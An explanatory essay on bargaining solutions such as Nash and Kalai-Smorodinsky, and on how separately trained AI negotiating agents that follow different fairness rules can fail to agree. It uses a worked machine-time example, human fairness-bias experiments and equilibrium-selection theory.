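# Incompatible bargaining solutions and normative disagreement between AI agents

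## Bargaining problems and the rules proposed for dividing a gain

In a bargaining problem, several agreements would leave every party better off than no agreement, but the parties prefer different ones. Unions and employers face such problems over wages, states over treaties, and software agents when two companies send them to negotiate a contract. Since 1950, economists and mathematicians have proposed several bargaining solutions, rules that pick one division of the gain for every bargaining problem. Each well-known rule rests on a defensible idea of fairness or efficiency, but the rules often pick different divisions for the same problem.

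*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes companies that train negotiating AI systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a bargaining rule. These systems may use inconsistent principles to choose among mutually beneficial outcomes, which is called normative disagreement, and can then fail to reach a deal that both sides want.

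### What makes up a bargaining problem

Suppose two agents, A and B, have to agree on how to divide 120 hours of machine time. A gains 2 points per hour. B gains 1 point per hour and can use at most 80 hours. If they make no deal, both get 0 points. The points are utilities, which measure how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, including gambles between outcomes.

The standard model of such a case comes from *The Bargaining Problem* by the mathematician John Nash (1950). The model has two parts, the set of payoff pairs that the parties could reach by agreeing and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. In the machine example, the disagreement point is (0, 0), with A's payoff written first. An agreement needs the consent of both parties, but either can bring about the disagreement point alone by saying no, as Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative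 Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Nash also assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes.

Some divisions of the 120 hours are wasteful. If A gets 30 hours, B gets 90 but can use only 80, so 10 hours sit idle that A could have used without any loss to B. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Here the Pareto-optimal divisions are those that give A at least 40 hours and B all the rest. Their payoffs run from (80, 80) to (240, 0), with A losing 2 points for each point that B gains. The agents can also agree to toss a coin between two divisions, which is why the theory usually assumes that the set of payoff pairs is convex, meaning that it has no dents.

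Self-interest doesn't narrow the line down any further. Suppose each agent names the number of hours it wants without seeing the other's number. If the two demands add up to no more than 120, both agents get what they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. When A and B each name 60, neither can do better by changing its demand alone, since asking for more would leave it with nothing and asking for less would get it fewer hours. A set of strategies with this property is called an equilibrium. Demands of 72 and 48 are also an equilibrium, as are demands of 100 and 20. Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. Game theorists have general criteria for choosing among equilibria, such as risk dominance, which favours the one that is safer to play when you are unsure what the other side will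 do. Bargaining solutions are instead based on the properties a good division should have.

Kıbrıs explains that a bargaining solution can be read as a prediction of what rational bargainers would end up with, as Nash intended his, or as advice of the kind an impartial arbitrator might give. A developer who writes a rule into an agent would naturally read it as advice, but will presumably also care whether the agents on the other side are likely to accept it.

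### Four rules and four answers

The payoffs of A and B are a and b, and their payoffs at the disagreement point are a₀ and b₀. "Best a" is the highest payoff A could get from any deal B would accept, and "best b" is the same for B.

| Rule | What it picks | Hours (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | the largest product (a − a₀) × (b − b₀) | 60, 60 | (120, 60) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the highest payoffs at which (a − a₀) / (best a − a₀) = (b − b₀) / (best b − b₀) | 72, 48 | (144, 48) |
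| Egalitarian | the highest payoffs at which a − a₀ = b − b₀ | 40, 80 | (80, 80) |
| Utilitarian | the largest sum a + b | 120, 0 | (240, 0) |

Each of these rules can be written as a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the parties jointly. Following the rule then means finding the outcome with the best score.

The Nash solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. If A gets h hours, that product is 2h × (120 − h), which is largest when each party gets 60 hours. Nash derived this rule from four axioms. The outcome should be Pareto-optimal. If the situation is symmetric between the parties, they should get equal payoffs. Changing the scale used to measure one party's utility should not change the deal. Removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant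 alternatives.

The machine-hours example shows how Nash's proof works. The scale condition lets us divide all of A's payoffs by 120 and all of B's by 60. The Pareto-optimal line then consists of pairs that add up to 2, and it would be symmetric if B's limit of 80 hours didn't cut off one end. Without that limit, symmetry and Pareto-optimality leave only the point (1, 1), which is (120, 60) before rescaling. Restoring the limit removes only divisions that give B more than 80 hours, so (1, 1) is still available and, by the fourth condition, remains the answer. Nash's general proof is the same argument with an arbitrary set in place of the machine hours.

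Models of haggling provide separate support for the Nash solution. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two players take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds, and value a later deal less than an earlier one. The game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium, and its payoffs approach the Nash solution as the players become more patient.

The fourth condition is the weakest. B's limit of 80 hours has no effect on the Nash solution, though one could reasonably think that it should, because B has less to gain from the machine than it would without the limit. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, notes that Luce and Raiffa were already criticising the condition in 1957, in their textbook *Games and Decisions*. Oddly, the Nash solution can also leave one agent worse off when the pair's options improve. Suppose the agents find a way of sharing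 the machine that yields (200, 50), and can also choose any gamble between it and the old options. Every old division is still available, and neither agent's best possible payoff has changed. Yet the Nash solution moves to (200, 50), and B drops from 60 points to 50.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the disputed condition and proved that only one rule, different from Nash's, meets the new set of conditions. Their replacement, usually called individual monotonicity, requires that if the set of options grows and the other party's best possible payoff stays the same, you do not end up worse off. The resulting rule gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain. A could get at most 240 and B at most 80, so the rule picks the best available point where the payoffs are in a 3 to 1 ratio. That point is (144, 48), where each side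 gets 60% of its maximum. When (200, 50) also becomes available, the rule raises B's payoff from 48 to about 57.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If B's limit is removed, B's best possible payoff rises from 80 to 120, the ratio of best payoffs becomes 2 to 1, and the solution moves to 60 hours each. The limit therefore reduces B's share by 12 hours, although it only rules out divisions that neither this rule nor Nash's would have picked. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether an outcome you could have hoped for, but would never have got, affects the strength of your claim. Steinerberger cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky than to Nash.

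The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has another drawback. Removing B's limit in the machine-hours example only adds options, but A's payoff falls from 144 to 120. Stastny and colleagues therefore overstate the rule's properties when they say that higher payoffs never make anyone worse off under it. Kıbrıs notes that the rule satisfies individual monotonicity but not strong monotonicity.

The egalitarian solution does satisfy strong monotonicity: neither side ever loses when the options expand, so neither agent has a reason to hide a discovery that would help the pair. It gives both sides the same gain over the disagreement point, which here means 80 points each, with A working 40 hours and B working 80. This total of 160 points is the lowest of the four. The usual source for the rule is Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, and according to Kıbrıs it is the only rule that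 combines strong monotonicity with symmetry and two milder requirements.

Insisting on equal gains can also waste part of the possible gain. If B has another machine to fall back on, worth 30 points, the disagreement point is (0, 30). B can get no more than 80, a gain of 50, so strictly equal gains would limit A to 50, even though A could get 80 without B getting any less. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by requiring the egalitarian outcome to also be Pareto-optimal.

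The utilitarian solution is the simplest, since it only maximises the total. Every hour is worth 2 points to A and 1 point to B, so A gets every hour and the total is 240. The solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and puts every resource where it produces the most. But its formula leaves out the disagreement point. If B could get 30 points without a deal, the utilitarian solution would still be (240, 0), and B would do better to walk away. The usual repair, which Kıbrıs mentions, is to consider only agreements that leave each party at least as well off as no deal. That would give (180, 30), and B would still gain nothing by agreeing. Steinerberger connects this with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that maximising the total means giving it everything. Steinerberger's example shows that even a slight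 advantage can have nearly this effect. As one party's advantage shrinks towards zero, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions approach an even split, while the utilitarian solution still gives that party almost everything.

### Whether the two agents' points share a unit

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules require comparing the parties' utilities, which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules do not, and this matters a good deal for agents built by different people. Equalising or adding two gains makes sense only if a point for A is worth as much as a point for B. Nash's theory includes no such comparison. A party's utilities represent only that party's own preferences, and multiplying them all by the same positive number represents those preferences equally well.

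Changing A's payoffs from 2 points an hour to half a point, with everything else the same, doesn't change A's preferences. The Nash solution is still 60 hours each, and Kalai-Smorodinsky still gives A 72 hours and B 48. But the egalitarian solution now gives A 80 hours instead of 40, and the utilitarian solution gives A 40 hours and B 80, instead of giving A all 120. A developer who wanted a better deal would therefore have a motive to write its agent's payoffs in small numbers against an egalitarian counterpart and in large numbers against a utilitarian one.

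Fixing the scale, for instance by setting each side's best possible gain to 1 before adding, makes the utilitarian rule independent of the units the agents started with. In the machine example, this version gives B its full 80 hours and A the other 40, the same division as the egalitarian rule in the original points. This is 80 hours away from the original utilitarian division, so two agents could both describe themselves as utilitarian and still disagree by that much.

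Comparing the parties' utilities is most clearly legitimate in a case given by Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, where the parties are dividing a resource and each one's utility is the amount of money it would be willing to pay for its share. If two firms value the 120 hours in dollars, it makes sense to add up the dollars or to equalise them. It is much less obvious what to add when one agent's score comes from research output and the other's from customer satisfaction. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, distinguishes comparisons that aim at efficiency, meaning the largest total, from comparisons that aim at an equitable sharing of the gain. This is roughly the difference between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Equity can also mean something other than equal gains. Rachmilevitch discusses a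 rule that equalises what each side gives up relative to its best outcome, which yields roughly (187, 27) for the machine hours.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules don't need a common unit, but they still depend on each side's attitude to risk. Kıbrıs works through a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. If both sides are indifferent to risk, both rules set the tariff at one half. If only the country becomes more cautious about gambles, the Nash tariff falls to one third and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff to about 0.38. Under either rule the more cautious side gets worse terms, so each side has a reason to appear bolder than it is.

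Some pairs of rules stay much closer together than others. Steinerberger rescales every two-party problem so that 0 is no deal and 1 is each side's best outcome, then looks for the case in which two rules' solutions are furthest apart. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can be at most about 0.37 apart, while the utilitarian solution can be as much as 0.71 from either. In the machine-hours example, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are about 0.18 apart on this scale, or 12 hours. He takes the closeness as a sign that both rules are reasonable. It may not help much when two agents each insist on a different rule, since a deal can fail over 12 hours as easily as over 80.

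## How two fair-minded agents can fail to agree

Suppose A's developer built it to follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, while B's developer chose equal gains. Each agent knows the other's payoffs and applies its own rule correctly. A claims 72 of the machine's 120 hours and B claims 80, for a total of 152, which is 32 too many. If neither lowers its claim, both get 0 points, although any split that gave each some hours would have been better for both.

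If the agents swap rules, A follows equal gains and claims 40 hours, and B follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and claims 48. Their claims total 88 hours, which leaves 32 unused. A gets 80 points and B gets 48. A would have done better if both had followed Kalai-Smorodinsky, and B if both had followed equal gains.

Underclaiming is easier to repair than overclaiming. The agents can see the idle hours and divide them as a second, smaller bargaining problem, with (80, 48) as the disagreement point. If they apply their rules again, A asks for about 11 of the 32 hours and B for 16, which leaves about 5. After overclaiming, they have no partial deal to build on and the same two incompatible claims.

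Whenever two rules divide the hours differently, the agents' claims exceed the supply if each agent follows the rule that gives it more, and fall short by the same number of hours if the agents swap rules.

| Rules | Hours claimed if each agent has the rule that favours it | Hours claimed if they swap |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 132 | 108 |
| Nash, egalitarian | 140 | 100 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian | 152 | 88 |
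| Kalai-Smorodinsky, utilitarian | 168 | 72 |
| Nash, utilitarian | 180 | 60 |
| Egalitarian, utilitarian | 200 | 40 |

If developers picked bargaining rules without regard to whom the rules favour, their agents would overclaim about as often as they underclaimed. Experiments with people suggest that the choice is rarely neutral.

The size of the mismatch depends on the problem as well as on the rules. On Steinerberger's scale, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains divisions of the machine hours are about 0.48 apart, further than the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can ever be. Those two are furthest apart in a problem where one party can get its maximum while the other still gets half of its own. The Nash solution is that outcome, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side two thirds of its maximum. Steinerberger rescales every problem first, so the six rules he compares don't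 include equal gains in the agents' own points. Depending on the units, equal gains can give almost everything to either party, even in a problem where the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give both sides nearly their maximum. Equal gains can therefore end up further from those two solutions than his rescaled utilitarian solution ever does.

The continuous Raiffa solution, which dates from 1953 and is one of Steinerberger's six rules, could serve as a compromise, but only if both agents adopt it. Under this rule, the parties move away from no deal in tiny steps, and each side's gain at every step is proportional to what it can still hope to gain. The result is never more than about 0.21 from Nash or 0.19 from Kalai-Smorodinsky. For the machine hours, it gives roughly 64 to A and 56 to B. If A stays with Kalai-Smorodinsky and B alone moves from Nash to Raiffa, their combined claims drop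 from 132 hours to about 128, and there is still no deal.

### Why symmetric problems are easier

In some bargaining problems, one outcome satisfies all four rules. Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, for every payoff pair (a, b) that the players can reach, they can also reach (b, a). Their example is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach the payoffs are (3, 2), if both choose Stravinsky they are (2, 3), and if they choose differently both get 0. They can toss a coin that both can see and go to the concert it picks, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal gains all recommend the coin toss, and the utilitarian rule allows it because the total is 5 at either concert. Likewise, if B valued every machine hour as much as A does and could use all 120,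 an even split would satisfy all four rules.

The coin works only if both players will accept it. Stastny and colleagues assume they will, reasoning that developers who know the risk of failure would not insist on an outcome that no impartial rule supports. A rule is impartial if it gives the same result when the two parties swap places.

If the payoffs are (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, the solutions disagree again. The utilitarian rule picks Bach, which has the higher total (5 against 4). The egalitarian rule picks Stravinsky, which gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. A fair coin toss between them gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), which have the largest product, so it is the Nash solution. It is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because it gives each player three quarters of its best possible payoff. A utilitarian agent that always plays Bach and an egalitarian agent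 that always plays Stravinsky will both get nothing when they meet.

This disagreement depends entirely on comparing the two players' points. If we halve the first player's payoffs, which doesn't change its preferences, the two concerts are worth (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the game is symmetric. Two agents that refused to compare utilities would therefore agree to toss the coin. The machine-hours case is harder, because no change of units removes B's limit of 80 hours. The limit affects the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but not Nash's, so even agents that agree never to compare utilities can end up 12 hours apart.

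Some stubborn demands are self-interested rather than principled. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with two good outcomes, (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but no impartial welfare function would choose it, because it has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less. A player who holds out for it is pushing for its own advantage, whereas normative disagreement is a conflict between outcomes that impartial rules do support.

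### What remains when both sides know everything

In the standard economic model, informed bargainers waste nothing. David Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) analyses the game of alternating offers that supports the Nash solution. The first offer already reflects everything that could happen later, and the other side accepts it at once. Autor suggests that real negotiations may go so differently because of uncertainty, strategy, hostility and bias.

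Private information can cause trouble. If A didn't know that B can use only 80 hours, B might hide the limit to get better terms, and A might dismiss B's honest refusals as bluffing. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges's article on how separately built AI systems might end up fighting, treats this as a separate problem. Parties with private information need to start from the same beliefs about what the other might be hiding. If they don't, one side may consider its threat credible while the other takes it for a bluff, even if both reason well. A dispute can involve both private information and normative disagreement. But in the machine-hours case, both agents already know the payoffs, and their claims still add up to 152 hours.

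Each agent's fairness rule can be private information, since an agent can know exactly what the other gains from every hour without knowing what the other considers fair. Disclosing the rules would help if one agent were willing to compromise. If both insist on their own rules, they would learn only how much those rules differ.

Many deals fail because one side would gain by breaking them later, so the other can't trust its promise. That isn't the problem here, because an agreement on 72 and 48 hours is an equilibrium, and neither A nor B would gain by breaking it. Torges likewise notes that agreements in coordination games in general are mostly self-enforcing. The ability to make binding commitments can even make matters worse here, since an agent can commit itself to refusing.

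### Why an agent would refuse a deal that beats nothing

If A knew that B accepted any offer worth more than 0 points, A could offer a single hour and B would take it. An agent known to turn down unfair offers is harder to exploit, and Torges gives this as a reason for an agent to commit to a standard. The commitment can also arise without anyone choosing it. Agents trained against one another could come to refuse low offers because refusing got them better results, and agents trained on human behaviour could copy it from people, who often turn down low offers in ultimatum games. Developers may also build the commitment in to bind their agent before the other side binds its own, a contest Torges calls a commitment race.

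An agent may also dislike unfair terms. In Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the economist George Loewenstein describes how people often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they see as unfair. To see how strong this dislike must be to prevent a deal, suppose each hour that an agent falls short of its fair share hurts it c times as much as an hour is worth to it. A, which considers 72 hours fair, then prefers a deal to nothing if it gets at least 72c/(1 + c) hours. B, which considers 80 fair, needs at least 80c/(1 + c). If c is 1, these minimums are 36 and 40 hours, well within the 120 available, and they still fit as long as c is no more than 3.75. A moderate concern for fairness therefore rules out some deals but not all. If c is higher than 3.75, no division is better for both than no deal, and refusing is rational given what each agent wants. The payoffs of 2 points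 and 1 point per hour then no longer describe those wants.

The usual objection, that a rational agent would accept whatever is on offer if the alternative is nothing, is a good argument when one side has already moved. If A can see that B has irrevocably claimed 80 hours, A's best reply is to claim 40, whatever A thinks of B's principle. Torges accepts this and expects agreement when one party acts first and the other can see what it did. Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, reaches a related result in a model of ultimatum bargaining between people whose ideas of fairness favour themselves. Deals break down in her model because of naive proposers, who don't understand their own bias. Presumably a proposer who did understand it could make an offer the other side would accept.

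When the agents move at the same time, the advice to accept applies to both, so it doesn't tell them which one should concede. Suppose each agent either insists on its own rule's answer or concedes the other's. If A concedes, it gets 80 points for certain. If A insists, it gets 144 when B concedes and nothing when B insists too. A therefore does better by insisting if it expects B to concede more than about 56% of the time. For B, the threshold is 60%. In one equilibrium, the agents choose at random, with A conceding 60% of the time and B 56%. Both insist in about 18% of cases and get nothing, and both concede in a third of cases and leave 32 hours idle. On average A gets 80 points and B gets 48, which is no more than they would get by always conceding. There are also equilibria in which one agent always concedes and the other always insists, but each agent prefers the one in which the other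 concedes.

The agents could also negotiate again after a failure. If they are dividing machine time, this would undo most of the harm, provided that neither is bound to its first claim. Torges considers the same objection for conflicts between powerful AI systems and replies that irrevocable commitments or highly destructive weapons could make a later deal impossible.

### How people's ideas of fairness follow their position

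Experiments with people show that fairness judgments depend on which side someone is on, and that the resulting gaps make agreement harder. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998) summarises a study by Messick and Sentis (1979) in which one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10 hours. Participants who imagined having worked the 10 hours thought, on average, that fair pay for those hours was $35.24, while those who imagined having worked the 7 hours thought it was $30.29. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71 and equal total pay would be $25, so the first group's average was close to equal hourly pay and the second group's was about halfway between the two.

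To study lawsuits, Babcock and her colleagues paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that the other had read them too. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, a judge's award of $30,560 decided the case. The students didn't know the amount, but each had to guess it before bargaining and earned a reward for a close guess.

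The plaintiff's guess was on average $6,562 higher than the defendant's among the 39 pairs that settled, and $41,800 higher among the 10 that didn't. The researchers had also asked roughly half of the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest, and the average gap between their guesses was $4,676 rather than $21,783. Listing weaknesses gave nobody any new facts, so the difference must have come from how the students weighed the evidence they already had. Warning people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments. The people warned expected the other side to be biased but considered themselves immune.

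The students disagreed at least partly in their predictions of what a judge had decided, and a pair could in principle share the same idea of fairness and still make very different guesses. The experiment shows that identical information doesn't guarantee agreement, but it is less direct evidence about people who apply different rules of division.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues, reports an earlier experiment that used the same case to test where the bias comes from. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, and others only afterwards, just before the negotiation. Those who learned their role first failed to settle more often. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). They also found fewer settlements in that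 group, but the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still describe the replication as successful because the results point in the same direction. It seems safer to rely on that direction than on the size of the original effect.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found some evidence of a similar bias among experienced negotiators. Autor cautions that the negotiators may have answered the survey strategically and that other differences between school districts could explain the results.

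*Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2003) reports the experiment closest to the machine-hours case. It paired 90 students in Vienna as the heads of two departments in an imaginary firm. The one who did better in a general knowledge quiz earned a claim to a salary of 1,660 points, and the other a claim to 830. Depending on a roll of the dice, the firm's budget then usually shrank from 2,490 to 2,050 points, too little to cover both claims. The pair had 15 minutes to agree on a division, and if they failed, both got nothing.

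At this stage the game was completely symmetric. Earlier experiments with symmetric bargaining had almost always produced an even split, but here the average agreement gave the quiz winner 60.5%, and only 11% of agreements were even. The players' history did not affect the payoffs, but it introduced a second principle, division in proportion to the old claims. Symmetric games therefore don't guarantee agreement, because one agent may think that something outside the payoffs matters.

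Before bargaining, Gächter and Riedl asked the students in private what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Winners said on average that the winner should get 64.0%, and losers said 61.6%. In 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares that the two students considered fair for themselves added up to more than the whole budget. These pairs made smaller and later concessions than the other pairs, and took 737 seconds on average to reach an agreement, compared with 435 for the others.

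Different ideas of fairness clearly slowed these negotiations down, but the evidence that they caused outright failure is weaker. Seven pairs, about 16%, failed to agree and ended with nothing. Their fairness judgments differed by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the pairs that agreed, but with so few failures the difference was not statistically significant. However, the failed pairs' opening offers were twice as far apart, and opening offers were related to what people considered fair.

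Gächter and Riedl also ran a control experiment with 22 pairs, in which the students said what division they thought was fair before they took the quiz. This time, future winners and losers gave nearly the same answers, but the answers no longer predicted how they bargained. About 23% of the pairs failed to agree, not significantly different from the rate in the main experiment. The researchers suggest that people reconsidered what was fair once they knew who had won.

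## Choosing among several possible agreements

Game theory usually predicts what rational players will do by looking for an equilibrium. This hardly narrows the prediction for A and B, because any two claims that add up to exactly 120 hours form an equilibrium. Some equilibria leave both agents with 0 points. If both claim all 120 hours, for example, neither can gain by changing its claim alone.

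*Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002) revisits Nash's reason for studying equilibria. A theory of rational play should recommend one strategy to each player, and players who know the theory should have no reason to depart from it. The recommended strategies must therefore form an equilibrium. This requirement rules out strategies that don't form an equilibrium, but when a game has many equilibria, they all meet it, and the theory needs another way to choose among them.

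Assuming that both agents are rational and know this about each other excludes even less. Claiming 72 hours is A's best choice if it expects B to claim 48, and claiming 80 is B's best choice if it expects A to claim 40. A rational B would claim 48 if it expected A to claim 72, and a rational A would claim 40 if it expected B to claim 80. Game theorists call strategies that can be justified this way rationalizable. All four claims are rationalizable, so two rational agents can each have a defensible expectation about the other and still end up with nothing.

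Agreeing on a rule helps but is not always enough. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, points out that several combinations of strategies can be optimal under the same welfare function, so two developers who share one can still build agents that clash. Suppose an hour were worth 2 points to B as well as to A. Every division that gives A at least 40 hours and B the rest would then total 240 points, so the utilitarian rule would rank giving A 40 hours and giving it all 120 equally.

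Repeated dealings create more equilibria, because the agents can punish departures from whatever pattern they have settled into. Repetition also gives each agent a reason to hold out. As Torges notes, losing one round can be worthwhile if it gets the other side to offer better terms later.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The best-known attempt to single out one equilibrium is *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, which the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988. Its two criteria are payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that is better for every player than the alternatives, and risk dominance, which favours the safer choice.

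Payoff dominance and risk dominance can conflict. Suppose two agents each choose between joining a shared project and working separately. Working separately always earns an agent 7 points. Joining earns it 10 points if the other agent also joins and nothing otherwise. Both joining is payoff-dominant, but both working separately is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in such cases, though Harsanyi later reversed this choice.

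Payoff dominance can't decide a bargaining problem, because the candidates are all Pareto-optimal and none is better for both sides. That leaves risk dominance, which has a simple test when there are two players with two strategies each. For each equilibrium, the test multiplies the losses each player would take by being the only one to switch to its other strategy. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other.

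Suppose that A and B consider only the Kalai-Smorodinsky division and the equal-gains division of the machine hours.

| | B claims 48 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | B claims 80 (equal gains) |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims 72 (Kalai-Smorodinsky)** | 144, 48 | 0, 0 |
| **A claims 40 (equal gains)** | 80, 48 | 80, 80 |

If both agents follow Kalai-Smorodinsky and A alone switches to equal gains, A drops from 144 points to 80, a loss of 64. If B alone switches, their claims exceed the supply and B loses all 48 of its points. The product of these losses is 64 × 48 = 3072. If both follow equal gains, A would lose 80 points by switching alone to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B would lose 32, for a product of 80 × 32 = 2560. Kalai-Smorodinsky has the larger product, so it risk-dominates equal gains. Changing the units of either agent's points would multiply both products by the same number, so for given claims the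 test doesn't require comparing the agents' utilities.

Kamijo's *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game* (2023) justifies multiplying the losses in terms of the agents' beliefs. A doesn't know what probability B assigns to A claiming 72 hours, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. B will insist on 80 hours only if that probability is below 0.4, so A concludes that B will claim 48 hours with probability 0.6. This is just high enough for A to claim 72, which is the better choice whenever the probability of B claiming 48 is above about 0.56.

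By the same reasoning, B estimates a probability of about 0.44 that A will claim 72 hours, which is above the 0.4 B needs to prefer claiming 48 hours. Both agents therefore choose the Kalai-Smorodinsky claims, but each agent's estimate exceeds its threshold by only about four percentage points. A would claim 40 hours if it thought that B would claim 48 hours with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6.

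Lecture slides from the University of Tokyo state the test using these thresholds. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if the two players' thresholds, meaning how confident each must be in the other before playing its part, add up to less than 1. The sum is about 0.96 for Kalai-Smorodinsky and about 1.04 for equal gains.

The test sometimes gives no answer. In the concert game with payoffs of (4, 1) for Bach, (2, 2) for Stravinsky and 0 for a mismatch, the products of the players' losses from switching alone are 4 × 1 and 2 × 2, a tie. Adding a fair coin toss as a third option doesn't break it. If one player follows the coin and the other always goes to Bach, they meet half the time and get average payoffs of (2, 0.5). If both follow the coin, they get (3, 1.5), so each would lose 1 by switching alone to Bach, for a product of 1. If both always go to Bach, the first player would lose 2 by switching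 alone to the coin and the second would lose 0.5, also for a product of 1. The coin toss also ties with Stravinsky.

### Why risk dominance is not a neutral referee

For the machine hours, the products of the deviation losses are 3072 and 2560. The products of the gains are 144 × 48 = 6912 and 80 × 80 = 6400. Subtracting 80 × 48 = 3840, the product of what the agents get when both claim too little, from each product of gains gives the corresponding product of losses. Kamijo proves that this relation holds for any two efficient divisions in the game where each side names its demand. Comparing deviation losses therefore always gives the same ranking as comparing the products of the gains, and the division with the largest product of gains is the Nash solution.

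So the Kalai-Smorodinsky division wins only when the Nash division is not an option. If the agents also consider the Nash division of 60 hours each, whose product is 120 × 60 = 7200, it risk-dominates both of the others, although neither developer chose the Nash rule. The utilitarian division, whose product is 0, loses to every division that leaves both agents with something. Kamijo's result holds for a wide range of preferences, including those of players who enjoy gambles. A developer could reasonably take it as another argument for the Nash solution, but one who has already rejected that solution as unfair has little reason to accept a tie-breaker that always leads to it.

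Risk dominance compares equilibria in pairs, and in some games these comparisons form a cycle. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, replaced the theory of the 1988 book with one that measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, estimates from this how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable. Van Damme concludes that the properties one might want of a rational recommendation can easily conflict.

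Even if there were only one criterion, the agents would not have to follow it. B can work out that risk dominance favours 72 and 48 hours and still claim 80, because its developer considers equal gains fair or because it expects A to give way. The agents would reach an agreement if each expected the other to follow the criterion, but the same is true of any other criterion, including one that favours B. Negotiating over which criterion to use would be another bargaining problem.

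### Why slight uncertainty can favour one equilibrium

There is a stronger argument for risk dominance than the one from equally likely beliefs. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied games whose payoffs are drawn from a range of possibilities and observed by each player with a small error. With two players and two strategies each, they proved that as the errors shrink towards zero, ruling out strategies that could never be best forces the players into the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if they don't have that criterion in mind.

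In an example from lectures at MIT, two players choose whether to invest. If both do, each gets θ, a number that describes how good the opportunity is. A player who invests alone gets θ − 1, and a player who doesn't invest gets 0. Whatever the other player does, investing is best when θ is above 1 and not investing is best when θ is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to invest and also an equilibrium for neither to.

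Now suppose each player sees θ with a small error. A player who sees a value just below 1 thinks there is about a 50% chance that the other saw a higher one. An opponent who saw a value above 1 will certainly invest, so investing has an expected payoff of at least about 0.5, and the player invests. Players who see slightly lower values can then count on those above them to invest, and the same reasoning repeats for lower and lower values. Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018) describe this as contagion. It stops at one half, where a 50% chance that the other player doesn't invest gives investing an expected payoff of zero. Not investing spreads upwards from 0 in the same way and stops at the same point. The risk-dominant equilibrium also changes from not investing to investing at one half.

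The argument applies to the machine hours only if, in some possible situations, an agent's best choice is the same whatever the other does. For instance, if A had another machine worth more than 80 points to it, it would never settle for 40 hours, and if hours beyond the fortieth were useless to A, it would never risk claiming 72. It also matters that the agents have only two claims to choose from. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the result to games with many players and actions, and finds that there is still only one outcome as the errors vanish, but that it can depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed. Two agents who can claim any number of hours might have no reason to think their errors are distributed in a way that favours one division over another.

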